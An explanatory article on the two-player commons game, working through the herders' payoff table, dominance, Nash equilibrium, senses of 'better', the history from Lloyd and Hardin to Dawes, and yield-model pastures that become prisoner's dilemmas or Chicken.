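# Why two self-interested users of a commons both overuse it, though both would gain from restraint

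## What is the two-player commons game, and in what sense is restraint better?

The two-player commons game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two people share a resource, such as a pasture, a fishing ground or a well, and each decides whether to use it lightly or heavily, which gives four possible outcomes. In the best-known version, each does better by using it heavily whatever the other does. So both use it heavily, and both end up with less than if both had held back. The same pattern among many users is called the "tragedy of the commons", after a 1968 essay by the biologist Garrett Hardin.

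### The herders' table

Two herders graze their animals on one public pasture. Each chooses between light use, which the grass can sustain indefinitely, and heavy use, which runs it down. They choose at the same time, so neither knows what the other has decided. Zeytoon-Nejad (2024), in *The Big Tradeoff averted*, put numbers on the story:

| | Herder 2: light use | Herder 2: heavy use |
|---|---|---|
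| **Herder 1: light use** | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| **Herder 1: heavy use** | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

The first number in each cell is Herder 1's payoff and the second is Herder 2's. If both graze lightly, the pasture lasts and each gets 50. If Herder 1 grazes lightly and Herder 2 grazes heavily, Herder 1 gets 20 and Herder 2 gets 60. If Herder 1 grazes heavily and Herder 2 grazes lightly, as in the bottom left cell, Herder 1 gets 60 and Herder 2 gets 20. If both graze heavily, each gets 30.

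The herders are the *players*. A *strategy* is a player's full plan for the game. Since each herder acts once and learns nothing beforehand, a strategy here is one of the two choices. The game is *symmetric* because the herders have the same options and would swap payoffs if they swapped places, so whatever holds for one holds for the other. It is also a *one-shot game*, meaning they play it once and have no later dealings that depend on it. The single choice can still have lasting effects. A herder who fixes the size of the herd once and lives with the result for twenty years is playing a one-shot game, and Zeytoon-Nejad's numbers include the long-run benefits of the pasture.

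A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about in it. For a herder, that includes milk and meat, and also a bad conscience or the neighbours' good opinion if the herder cares about them. A table of cash prizes is therefore a table of payoffs only for people who care about nothing but their own cash. "Self-interested" implies less here than in ordinary speech, since it means only that a player maximises his or her own payoff, whatever that payoff includes.

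The same problem can arise among unselfish people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a group whose members rationally pursue goals of any kind may all achieve less than if they had not pursued them individually. Suppose each herder gives all the milk to a different orphanage and cares only about the children there. The table could be the same, and both orphanages would then get less milk than if both herders had shown restraint.

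### Best replies, dominance and equilibrium

A player's *best reply* is the choice that gives that player the most, given what the other player does. If Herder 2 grazes lightly, Herder 1 gets 50 from light use and 60 from heavy use, so heavy use is the best reply. If Herder 2 grazes heavily, Herder 1 gets 20 from light use and 30 from heavy use, so heavy use is again the best reply. A *strictly dominant strategy* gives a player more than any alternative, whatever the other player does. Heavy use is strictly dominant for Herder 1 and, by symmetry, for Herder 2.

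Heavy grazing is each herder's dominant strategy, so Herder 1 would graze heavily even after learning for certain what Herder 2 had decided. Zeytoon-Nejad attributes overgrazing partly to uncertainty about the other herder and partly to a mistaken belief that other people will hold back. Both may be common on real pastures, but the payoffs in the table lead to overgrazing without either.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Mutual overuse, where both herders graze heavily, is an equilibrium because a herder who switched to light grazing while the other carried on would drop from 30 to 20. Mutual restraint, where both graze lightly, is not, because either herder could go from 50 to 60 by switching to heavy grazing. The two outcomes in which only one herder grazes heavily also fail, because the light user could go from 20 to 30 by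 switching. Mutual overuse is therefore the only equilibrium, and players can be stuck in an equilibrium even if they all dislike it, since none of them has a reason to change alone.

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T, for "temptation", is the payoff to the only heavy user (60). R, for "reward", is the payoff to each player when both show restraint (50). P, for "punishment", is the payoff to each when both overuse the pasture (30). S, for "sucker", is the payoff to the only light user (20). The names are a little misleading, since neither player is rewarding or punishing the other, and most writers just use the letters.

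A two-player game in which T > R > P > S is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Heavy use is the best reply to light use because T > R, and the best reply to heavy use because P > S, so it is each player's dominant strategy. But because R > P, both players do worse when both use the commons heavily than when both use it lightly.

The outcome is the same whatever the size of the gaps between the payoffs, as long as their order is the same. CORE Econ's *Dominant strategy equilibrium and the prisoners' dilemma*, a unit of an economics textbook, describes two farmers with adjacent fields who choose between a cheap poison that leaks into their shared water and a method that uses beneficial insects. A farmer gets 4 if only he uses poison, 3 if both use insects, 2 if both use poison, and 1 if only he uses insects. The gaps between these payoffs are equal, unlike those in the herders' table, but the order is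 the same, so both farmers still choose the option that harms the shared resource.

### Two senses of "better"

"Better" can mean two things when we say the herders would do better to hold back, and one of them requires much stricter conditions on the payoffs.

In the weaker sense, mutual restraint is better than mutual overuse because it raises each herder's payoff from 30 to 50. A change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off is called a *Pareto improvement*, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. This comparison is only between each herder's own payoffs, so it holds even if nobody can say whether Herder 1's 50 amounts to as much happiness as Herder 2's. In *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1974) used the term "deficient equilibrium" for an outcome like mutual overuse, in which neither player has a reason to change its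 own choice while the other's stays the same, though both would prefer another available outcome.

This test does not rank mutual restraint against the outcomes in which only one herder grazes heavily. If Herder 1 grazes heavily and Herder 2 lightly, a change to mutual restraint would raise Herder 2's payoff from 20 to 50 but lower Herder 1's from 60 to 50, so it is not a Pareto improvement. Mutual overuse is the only one of the four outcomes from which a Pareto improvement is possible. Arguing that mutual restraint is also better than the lopsided outcomes requires a different standard.

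Restraint is usually judged better by *total benefit*, the sum of the two payoffs. The total is 100 when both herders show restraint, 80 when only one does and 60 when neither does, so it rises by 20 with each herder who grazes lightly. This is the sense in which Zeytoon-Nejad calls mutual restraint the best social outcome. Mutual restraint also splits the benefit evenly, as does mutual overuse, but the split is uneven when only one herder shows restraint.

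Adding the payoffs assumes that a unit for Herder 1 is worth the same as a unit for Herder 2. Measuring Herder 2's benefits in a unit one tenth the size would multiply all of Herder 2's numbers by ten. The best replies and the Pareto improvement would stay the same, but mutual restraint would now total 50 + 500 = 550, while the outcome in which only Herder 2 grazes heavily would total 20 + 600 = 620. The ranking by total would be different even though nothing on the pasture had changed. A common scale has to come from something other than the order of each player's preferences, such as money values or a judgement about how much each herder's welfare matters.

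Even on a common scale, the order T > R > P > S does not guarantee that mutual restraint has the highest total. It does guarantee that restraint beats overuse, because 2R must exceed 2P whenever R exceeds P. To beat the lopsided outcomes as well, the payoffs must also satisfy

2R > T + S.

In the herders' table, mutual restraint totals 100 and a lopsided outcome totals 80, so the condition holds. If T rises from 60 to 90 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma with the same dominant strategies and equilibrium, and both herders still prefer mutual restraint to mutual overuse. But a lopsided outcome now totals 110, which is more than the 100 from mutual restraint. Dawes made the general point that the total payoff in a two-person dilemma need not rise with each player who cooperates.

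In this altered game, the two herders can do better than mutual restraint. If they tossed a fair coin to decide which of them would graze heavily, each could expect the average of 90 and 20, which is 55. Even without a shared coin, if each privately rolled a die and grazed heavily only on a six, each would average about 50.8, slightly more than the 50 from mutual restraint. The herders might not stick to such a scheme, but it shows that "both graze lightly" is not always the best outcome to use as a standard of comparison.

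A prisoner's dilemma is "pure" if no such randomising can improve on mutual restraint for both players. For symmetric games, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the condition as R ≥ ½(T + S), which is the inequality above with ties allowed. Kuhn and Moresi (1995), in *Pure and Utilitarian Prisoner's Dilemmas*, complained that a good definition of the game was surprisingly hard to find, and proposed separating pure from impure dilemmas and utilitarian from non-utilitarian ones. Utilitarians rank outcomes by total welfare. The herders' table is a convenient example because mutual restraint is better on every one of these tests, but that result depends on the numbers Zeytoon-Nejad picked.

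### From Lloyd's pasture to a game

The worry about shared pasture is older than game theory. Banner (2018), in *The Banality of the Commons*, traces it back to Aristotle, who thought that people take least care of what they hold in common, and through many English writers on farming. One of them, Walter Blith, complained in 1652 that every man put as many animals on the common as he could get, and added that once in four or five years a rot among the sheep wiped out everything the overstocker had gained at his neighbours' expense. Defenders of the English commons replied that established norms governed their use, so these fields were not open to all as the critics supposed.

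The modern account starts with lectures on population that William Forster Lloyd, a professor of political economy at Oxford, gave in 1832 and published in 1833. Lloyd began with two people who agree to work together and share the proceeds equally. Each would receive only half of the extra benefit from working harder and bear only half of the loss from slacking. Each therefore has half the motive for effort he would have working for himself, and every additional partner weakens that motive further.

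Lloyd asked, "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?" (quoted in an article on enclosure in The Land, a British magazine). His explanation, given in EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd*, compared a common with an enclosed field. If an owner adds cattle to his own full field, they take food from his other animals, and he gains nothing. If he adds them to a common, they take most of their food from other people's cattle. Lloyd used the pasture mainly as an illustration. On Banner's reading, he wanted to show that even people who could master their passions and calculate would go on having too many children. *Before the Tragedy of the Commons* (Wolloch, 2018) describes the pasture as a simile in a discussion of child labour and the working class.

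The game originated in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that studied military strategy. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher wanted to know whether people would learn to play a Nash equilibrium, so they had two colleagues play a game with the payoff order T > R > P > S a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker then made up a story to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Two prisoners sit in separate cells, and each may confess or keep silent. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both serve longer if both confess than if both keep silent. Silence corresponds to light use of the commons, and confession to heavy use. Many writers also credit Tucker with the name "prisoner's dilemma", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and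 Howard Raiffa.

Economists, meanwhile, were studying shared resources without using the prisoner's dilemma. In 1954 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon published a theory of fisheries that nobody owns. Boats keep joining such a fishery as long as they can make a profit, until the average boat only covers its costs and the fishing ground yields no surplus.

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, used Lloyd's example of a shared pasture, with each herdsman weighing the gain from one more animal against his small share of the damage. Readers soon remembered the essay for these few paragraphs about cattle, but its main subject, like Lloyd's, was population. It argued for limits on the freedom to have children, and its general remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

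Hardin gave no payoff table. Dawes (1973), in *The Commons Dilemma Game*, wrote down payoffs for any number of players, in which the user keeps the gain from heavy use and everyone shares the loss. With two players, this game is a prisoner's dilemma. Some prisoner's dilemmas do not fit Dawes's formula, but the herders' table does.

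## Why is heavy use the better choice whatever the other player does?

Heavy use is strictly dominant because it gives a herder 60 rather than 50 if the other grazes lightly, and 30 rather than 20 if the other grazes heavily. These comparisons don't explain why sharing a pasture would lead to such payoffs, but one clue is that heavy use is better by exactly 10 in both cases.

### A private gain and a shared cost

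One rule produces all four payoffs. A herder starts from 50, gains 10 by grazing heavily, and loses 30 if the other herder grazes heavily:

payoff = 50 + 10 (for own heavy use) − 30 (for the other's heavy use).

If both herders graze heavily, each gets 50 + 10 − 30 = 30. If only one does, the one grazing lightly gets 50 − 30 = 20. Switching from light to heavy grazing adds 10 to a herder's own payoff and takes 30 from the other's, so each switch lowers the total by 20.

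Dawes called a prisoner's dilemma of this kind "separable", because each choice amounts to a fixed payment to oneself plus a fixed payment to the other player. A herder who chooses light use gives the other herder 50 and himself or herself nothing. A herder who chooses heavy use gives the other 20 and himself or herself 10. Adding the payments from both herders' choices gives the payoffs in the table. Whatever the other herder does, heavy use adds 10 to a herder's own payoff and light use adds nothing, so a herder who cares only about that payoff will choose heavy use.

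The 10 and the 30 make sense if the heavy user keeps all the benefit but shares the damage. Suppose heavy grazing brings the user an extra benefit b = 40 in milk and meat, and does damage c = 60 to the grass. Both herds eat the same grass, so each herder bears half the damage, or 30. The heavy user gains 40 − 30 = 10, and the other herder loses 30. With an equal split, these are the only values of b and c that fit the table.

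Someone who owned the whole pasture would keep the extra animals off it, because heavy grazing would still bring in 40 but the owner would bear all 60 of the damage.

For other values of b and c, heavy use changes the user's own payoff by b − c/2, so it is dominant if c/2 is below b. Mutual overuse changes each herder's payoff by b − c compared with mutual restraint, so it leaves both worse off if b is below c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when both conditions hold:

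c/2 < b < c.

If the benefit is 40, the herders face this problem only when the damage is between 40 and 80. With damage of 30, they would be right to graze heavily, since each would come out 10 ahead when both did so. With damage of 90, each herder's own half would be 45, more than the benefit, so both would choose light use out of self-interest. When two people share a resource equally, then, this argument cannot explain overuse that destroys more than twice what it yields.

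*Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas*, a chapter in a book on shared resources, requires that a non-cooperative choice harm others more than it benefits the individual. For the herders, the harm is 30 and the gain is 10. This requirement is equivalent to b < c, because the harm to the other herder is c/2 and the user's net gain is b − c/2.

The herders need not share the damage equally. With b = 40 and c = 60, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as each herder bears between a third and two thirds of the damage. A herder who bore less than a third would be better off if both overused the commons than if both showed restraint. Dawes suggested that some industries are in this position, because they are exposed to the same dirty air as everyone else but profit far more from polluting it.

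### From two herders to many

With n herders sharing the damage equally, each heavy user bears only c/n of the damage he or she does. The condition becomes

c/n < b < c.

Keeping the benefit at 40 and the damage at 60 for each heavy user gives the following:

| Number of herders | Own share of the damage | Net gain from own heavy use | Payoff to each if all graze heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −20 | 30 |
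| 2 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 6 | 34 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 39.4 | 30 |

Everyone would get 50 if all grazed lightly, so general overuse leaves each herder 20 worse off, whatever the size of the group. But a herder's gain from their own heavy use rises towards 40 as the group grows. More wasteful overuse also becomes worthwhile to the user. With ten herders, heavy use is dominant for any damage below 400, so a herder would destroy 390 worth of grass for a net gain of 1.

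Hardin reasoned that a herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain he put at "nearly +1". All the herdsmen share the effects of the extra grazing, so the herdsman's own loss is "only a fraction of -1". Hardin concluded that the herdsman will keep adding animals without limit.

Taken literally, these figures imply almost no net loss to the group, because the animal brings its owner almost 1 and takes 1 from the group as a whole. A herdsman is tempted to add an animal whenever b exceeds c/n, but the group suffers much only if c is also well above b, which Hardin's figures do not show. Dawes pointed out that if the loss to society did not outweigh the defector's benefit, the result would merely be a redistribution of wealth, perhaps with a net increase.

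Dawes's commons dilemma game has this condition built in. Every player receives a basic sum. A player who "defects", which corresponds to heavy use, also receives a bonus d, and the group pays a fine of d + 1 that all n players share equally, including the defector. Each defection therefore costs the group 1 more than it brings the defector. The defector's own gain is

d − (d + 1)/n,

which is positive as long as d is greater than 1/(n − 1). This gain does not depend on how many others defect. In a later version, Dawes replaced the 1 with any positive amount λ. The herders' table is the case with a basic sum of 50, d = 40, λ = 20 and n = 2.

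In Dawes's example, each of ten players receives a basic sum of $20. A player who defects gets a $100 bonus but incurs a $120 fine, which all ten share equally. The defector pays only $12 of that fine and so gains $88 by defecting, whatever the other nine do. If all ten defect, they all end up with nothing.

The story Dawes told to illustrate the game does not quite fit it, because adding a bull usually leaves the owner better off but is not a dominant strategy. Ten people each keep one 1,000-pound bull on a common, and one extra bull would reduce the weight of every bull to 900 pounds. Whoever adds it has two 900-pound bulls and is 800 pounds better off, although the group has lost 100 pounds overall. Suppose each further bull takes another 100 pounds off every animal, which fits Dawes's remark that everyone ends up with nothing if all ten add one. The gain from adding a bull then shrinks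 as more people do it. Once nine people have added one, the tenth has a single 100-pound bull, and a second would reduce the weight of both to zero. In the formal game, defecting is dominant because every defection does the same damage.

Economists often describe the same problem in terms of contributions. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, analyse a public goods game, in which n players can pay into a common pool that multiplies each contribution by a factor r and shares the result equally. A contributor gets back r/n of each unit paid in, so contributing benefits the group if r exceeds 1 but the contributor only if r exceeds n. A herder who grazes lightly gives up 40 and saves the pasture 60, which makes r equal to 1.5. With two herders, the pair gains but the one who grazes lightly loses. Even when players differ in their contributions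 and multipliers, as they can in the paper's game, a player's incentive does not depend on what the others choose.

The shared loss can also be a lower chance of success. In a game by the psychologist David Messick, workers decide whether to pay a fee to join a union. The union's chance of success equals the proportion of workers who join, and if it succeeds, every worker gets a prize, including those who didn't join. Dawes proved that whenever this game is a dilemma, it is equivalent to the commons dilemma game. With two workers, a fee of 40 and a prize of 60 each, every expected payoff is 30 less than the corresponding payoff in the herders' game.

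It is less clear that dilemmas get worse as groups grow. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer objected in 1970 that a single contribution is not necessarily less likely to tip the balance in a larger group. Dawes replied that it usually is, since a candidate for city council is more likely than a candidate for governor to lose by three votes. The table above is based on the assumption that each herder's share of the damage falls in proportion to the number of herders. That may be wrong for a large common where each herd stays in its own area, because each herder would bear much of the damage done by his or her own herd, however many others grazed elsewhere.

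### Exploiting and being exploited

In the herders' table, a herder gains 10 from heavy use whatever the other does, because each heavy user does the same damage in either case. In terms of the four payoffs, T − R = P − S. Foster and colleagues call games with this property "additive", and most prisoner's dilemmas lack it. In their non-additive example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so a player gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates but only 1 if the other defects.

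In the prisoners' story, confessing can save a prisoner more time when the partner also confesses. In the version that Dawes quotes, a prisoner who confesses alone goes free while the silent partner serves ten years. If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both confess, they serve five years each. Confessing therefore saves a prisoner one year if the partner stays silent and five if the partner confesses.

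The two margins correspond to different motives. T − R is the gain from exploiting someone else's restraint, and P − S is the loss a player avoids by not holding back alone. Researchers call them "greed" and "fear", though *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses these names only to describe payoff differences, not players' feelings. A prisoner's dilemma has both. According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a game with only greed is Chicken, and one with only fear is a stag hunt.

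Removing one motive for heavy grazing leaves the other in place. Suppose an insurer compensated any herder who held back alone, raising that herder's payoff, S, from 20 to 40. Neither herder would then need to graze heavily for protection, but a herder whose neighbour held back could still gain 10 by grazing heavily.

### Why no other equilibrium exists

Suppose Herder 1 does not know what Herder 2 will do and assigns probability q to heavy use. On average, light use gives Herder 1

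50(1 − q) + 20q = 50 − 30q,

and heavy use gives

60(1 − q) + 30q = 60 − 30q.

Heavy use is better by 10 for every value of q. In any prisoner's dilemma, the advantage of heavy use is

(1 − q)(T − R) + q(P − S).

This is a weighted average of two positive numbers, so it is always positive.

The same calculation rules out equilibria in which the players randomise. A *mixed strategy* assigns probabilities to the choices, as when a herder rolls a die and grazes heavily only on a six. A herder who grazes lightly with probability p gets 10p less on average than one who always grazes heavily, so anyone with p above zero could gain by lowering it. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a chapter of a game theory textbook, uses weighted averages to prove the general result: if one action strictly dominates another, no player uses the inferior action with any positive probability in a Nash equilibrium. Mutual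 overuse is therefore the only equilibrium of the herders' game, even if they can randomise.

This argument requires strict dominance. If T fell from 60 to 50, a herder whose neighbour grazed lightly would get 50 from either choice. Mutual restraint would then be an equilibrium alongside mutual overuse, because neither herder could gain by abandoning it alone. This example contradicts the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which describes mutual defection as the only equilibrium even in games with such ties.

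### What the herders need to know

In many games, a player cannot choose well without predicting what others will do. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* includes an exercise in which two people can complete a task only if both make an effort. If completing the task adds 1 to each person's payoff and making an effort subtracts 0.4, effort is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the other is more than 40% likely to make one. Both making an effort is an equilibrium, and so is neither making one, so two rational people who know all the payoffs may still not know what to do.

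Osborne (2017), in the game theory lecture slides *ECO316*, separates the two requirements of a Nash equilibrium. Each player must be rational, meaning that the player's action is a best reply to some belief about the others, and those beliefs must be correct. In a prisoner's dilemma, rationality is enough, because the dominant action is the best reply to every belief.

Each herder therefore needs to know only his or her own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and not what the other herder wants or whether the other is rational. If locusts replaced Herder 2 and stripped the grass in some years but not others, Herder 1 would still graze heavily as long as the payoffs were the same.

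A small change to the table makes knowledge of the other herder matter. Suppose Herder 2 would get only 45, instead of 60, from being the only heavy user. Herder 2 would then do best by making the same choice as Herder 1. To predict that choice, Herder 2 has to know Herder 1's payoffs and expect Herder 1 to act on them. Herder 2 can then work out that Herder 1 will graze heavily, and will do the same. Both still get 30, but this outcome now depends on Herder 2 predicting Herder 1's choice correctly.

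### Uncertainty and ignorance

Heavy grazing is the better choice whatever a herder believes the other will do, so uncertainty about the other herder, which Zeytoon-Nejad partly blames, cannot cause the overuse. Even a herder who was guaranteed the other's restraint would gain 10 by grazing heavily, so neither herder has any reason to pay for information about the other's plans.

Zeytoon-Nejad also suggests that herders may overgraze pre-emptively, because they think their own restraint would prompt others to overgraze first. This may happen on real pastures, but it requires one herder to react to the other. Neither can do so in the one-shot game, since they choose at the same time.

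Uncertainty can cause overuse in other games. Runge (1981), in *Common Property Externalities*, argued that the tragedy of the commons is an "assurance problem", a decision under uncertainty, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance problem, a herder who could count on the others' restraint would want to hold back too. *Institutions Matter* also treats the herders' problem as closer to an assurance game, and attributes dominance in the prisoner's dilemma to barriers that stop the players from communicating and cooperating. With the payoffs in the herders' table, however, heavy use would still be dominant without those barriers, since 60 is more than 50 whether or not the herders can talk. Communication would end that dominance only if it led to an arrangement that changed the payoffs.

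Heavy grazing is the better choice even for a herder who knows the damage it does. A herder who knows that it does exactly 60 worth of damage, half of it to his or her own herd, still gains 10 overall. Hardin's herdsman also counts the damage, as the fraction of −1 in his calculation. Another common explanation is that people overuse a resource because they do not see the damage they are doing. Zeytoon-Nejad mentions a mistaken belief that overuse will not deplete the pasture. Hardin wrote that individuals benefit from their ability to deny the truth, and thought that education could counteract the tendency to do the wrong thing.

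Ignorance can lead to overuse, in which case information would help. Suppose heavy grazing did 90 worth of damage but the herders believed it did 60. Each would expect to gain 10 from it but would actually lose 5. Telling them the true figure would be enough to stop them, because light use would be in each herder's own interest. If the true figure is 60, they have no such mistake to correct.

Heavy use is dominant even when the damage is large enough for the user to notice. Each of the two herders bears half of the damage from his or her own heavy use, and heavy use is still the better choice whatever the other does. The temptation is stronger in a large group, where each user's effect can be too small to notice. Dawes gave the example of drivers deciding whether to buy anti-pollution devices for their cars, when a single car makes no appreciable difference to the air.

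### Does mutual overuse have the lowest total?

Mutual overuse, which Zeytoon-Nejad calls the worst collective outcome of the four, has the lowest total in the herders' table, at 60, but not in every prisoner's dilemma. The order T > R > P > S allows 2P to be either larger or smaller than T + S, the total when only one player holds back.

Suppose P rises from 30 to 45 and the other payoffs stay the same. Heavy use is still dominant, since 60 is more than 50 and 45 is more than 20. But the two herders now get a total of 90 when both overuse the pasture and 80 when only one does. If both are grazing heavily and one switches to light use, that herder loses 25 and the other gains only 15. A real pasture could work this way if one large herd ruined most of the grass and a second did little further harm. One herder's restraint would then do little for the pasture unless the other also held back.

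In the prisoners' story above, the prisoners serve ten years in total whether one confesses or both do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the condition under which mutual defection never gives the players a higher total payoff than when only one defects, P ≤ ½(T + S), and notes that definitions of the prisoner's dilemma do not seem to include it.

The herders' table meets this condition because a herder gains the same amount from heavy use whether the other herder shows restraint or not. If T − R = P − S, then T + S = R + P, so the combined payoff when only one herder overuses the commons is exactly halfway between the totals for mutual overuse and mutual restraint. For the herders, that is 80, halfway between 60 and 100.

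## When does a shared resource produce these payoffs?

In the herders' table, heavy use always adds 10 to a herder's payoff, because each heavy user gains a fixed 40 and does a fixed 60 worth of damage. In most pastures, these amounts vary. The more animals are already grazing, the less grass each additional animal finds, so the gain from heavy use depends on what the other herder is doing. Whether such a pasture still produces a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much more the heavy user takes.

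### A pasture that yields less as use grows

Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli (2021), in *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games*, describe a resource of size 1 from which each user takes an amount x and earns

payoff = x(1 − total take).

On a pasture, x can stand for the size of a herd, in units such that a total of 1 would strip the grass completely. Each unit of herd is then worth 1 minus the total, which is nearly 1 on an almost empty pasture, 1/2 on a half-used one and 0 on a full one. An owner who enlarges a herd gains animals but lowers the value of every animal on the pasture.

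A standard model of fisheries has the same form. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) describes the sustainable catch as a curve that rises with total fishing effort, peaks, and falls to zero at the effort that wipes out the stock. If boats share the catch in proportion to their effort, and effort is measured as a fraction of the level that wipes out the stock, then a boat with effort x gets a catch proportional to x(1 − total effort). This formula applies once the stock has settled at a steady level and leaves out how the stock changes before then.

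Two herders who wanted the largest total benefit would choose the combined take X that maximises X(1 − X), which is X = 1/2. If they split this evenly, each takes 1/4 and earns 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

A herder who considers only his or her own payoff has a different sum to do. If the other herder takes y, taking x earns x(1 − y − x). This is zero when x is 0 and again when x is 1 − y, and it is highest halfway between them, so the best reply is

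x = (1 − y)/2.

If one herder takes 1/4, the other's best reply is 3/8, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium, where each herder's take is a best reply to the other's, is 1/3 each. Each herder then earns 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which is 8/9 of the 1/8 each would earn from mutual restraint.

As in the herders' table, the herders overgraze because each counts only part of the damage. When both take 1/4, a small increase in one herd earns its owner 1/2 per unit added, but it also lowers the value of the animals already there, which costs each herder 1/4 per unit added. The owner therefore gains 1/4 per unit, while the pair as a whole gains nothing.

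The loss is small for two users and grows with the number of users. In the formulas that Gilles and colleagues give for n users, each user takes 1/(n + 1) in equilibrium, and the group earns 4n/(n + 1)² of the possible total. The group therefore earns three quarters of that total with three users, about a third with ten, and about 4% with a hundred.

### Equilibrium without dominance

Although both herders overuse this pasture in equilibrium, no amount is dominant. A herder's best reply is to take 1/2 of the pasture's capacity if the other takes nothing, 3/8 if the other takes 1/4, and 1/4 if the other takes 1/2. So even a self-interested herder would take the restrained amount, 1/4, if he or she expected the other to take 1/2.

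Reasoning can still lead both herders to 1/3, but they need to know more than in the original game, where knowing their own payoffs was enough. A rational herder never takes more than 1/2, because taking 1/2 earns more than taking any larger amount, whatever the other does. A herder who knows that the other is rational therefore expects the other to take at most 1/2, and so takes at least 1/4 in reply. If each knows that the other has reasoned this far, neither takes more than 3/8. One more step rules out everything below 5/16, including 1/4, and further steps bring both closer to 1/3.

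*The Tragedy of the Commons as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Carrozzo Magli, Della Posta and Manfredi, 2021) reports a 1997 claim by Romagny and colleagues that the two-player commons game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when players can choose from a continuous range. The paper tries to meet this objection by letting a player add a second cow with some probability, so that the expected number of cows can take any value between one and two. But randomising between two herd sizes differs from choosing a size in between. If heavy use is dominant, it beats any such mixture, but an intermediate amount may be better still.

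### A choice between two amounts

A two-by-two table gives each user only two amounts to choose between, and someone has to pick them. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage commons, did this for Hardin's pasture in a text that Teaching American History published as *Reflections on the Commons*. If L is the largest number of animals that the meadow can feed well for a season, each of two herders cooperates by grazing L/2. In the yield model, the corresponding amount is half of the best total, or 1/4.

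Let light use be 1/4, then, and heavy use some larger amount H. The four payoffs are

- T = H(3/4 − H)
- R = 1/8
- P = H(1 − 2H)
- S = (3/4 − H)/4.

If the other herder takes y, switching from light to heavy use changes a herder's payoff by

(H − 1/4)(1 − y − H − 1/4).

The first factor is positive, so heavy use is better whenever H + 1/4 + y is less than 1. This requires H to be below 1/2 if the other herder grazes lightly (y = 1/4), and below 3/8 if the other grazes heavily (y = H).

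Heavy use is therefore dominant for H between 1/4 and 3/8. Each herder also gets more from mutual restraint than from mutual overuse, because R − P equals 2(H − 1/4)², which is positive, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If H = 1/3, the equilibrium amount when each herder chooses freely, the payoffs are T = 20, R = 18, P = 16 and S = 15 after multiplying by 144 to remove the fractions.

For H between 3/8 and 1/2, each user's best reply is the opposite of the other's choice between light and heavy use, so the game is Chicken. Above 1/2, light use is dominant because a heavier herd would lower the value of its owner's animals too much to be worthwhile, even if the neighbour chose light use.

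Multiplying the payoffs by 400 instead puts mutual restraint at 50, as in the herders' table:

| Heavy amount H | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 54 | 50 | 48 | 45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.35 | 56 | 50 | 42 | 40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.40 | 56 | 50 | 32 | 35 | Chicken |
| 0.45 | 54 | 50 | 18 | 30 | Chicken |
| 0.60 | 36 | 50 | −48 | 15 | Light use dominant |

The last row's payoff is negative because the two herds together exceed the pasture's capacity, which Gilles and colleagues interpret as the destruction of the commons. If the herders could lose no more than their whole yield, that payoff would be 0 and light use would still be dominant.

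None of these rows matches the herders' table, in which each herder gets 30 from mutual overuse. On this pasture, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when P is above 37.5, which means that mutual overuse loses each herder less than a quarter of what restraint would give. When overuse is more destructive than that, a herder whose neighbour grazes heavily does better by holding back.

The name "Chicken" comes from a contest between two drivers who head straight for each other. The one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves they crash. With H = 0.40, the herders' game has two equilibria in which each herder makes a definite choice. In both, one grazes heavily and gets 56 while the other grazes lightly and gets 35. The total is 91, so the pasture is still overused, but by only one herder. Each would prefer that the other hold back.

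If nothing settles which herder holds back, Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each grazes heavily with probability 2/3. Each then gets an average payoff of 40, and both graze heavily four times in nine. Neither herder has a dominant strategy in Chicken, but mutual restraint is still not an equilibrium.

### When one herder's use changes what the other's earns

Harm is *separable* if one player's heavy use lowers the other's payoff by the same amount whatever the other player does. In the herders' table, that amount is 30. Switching to heavy use then changes a player's own payoff by the same amount in both columns of the table, so if heavy use is the better choice in one column, it is also better in the other.

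On the yield-model pasture, when one herder switches to heavy grazing, the other loses his or her own take multiplied by the increase in the first herder's take. With H = 1/3 and payoffs multiplied by 144, the switch lowers a light user's payoff by 3 (from 18 to 15) and a heavy user's by 4 (from 20 to 16). The heavy user has more animals on the pasture and so loses more when each becomes less valuable. As a result, switching to heavy use gains a herder 2 beside a light user but only 1 beside a heavy user.

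The economists Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston made separability prominent in a 1962 paper about firms that raise each other's costs. According to *Separability and vanishing externalities*, they defined harm between firms as separable if a firm's marginal cost does not depend on the level of the harm. Runge's 1981 doctoral thesis, *Institutions and Common Property Externalities*, applied the distinction to grazing. Separable harm adds a fixed amount to a herder's total cost, so the best herd size does not change. Non-separable harm changes the cost of the next animal, so the best herd size depends on how many animals the neighbour keeps.

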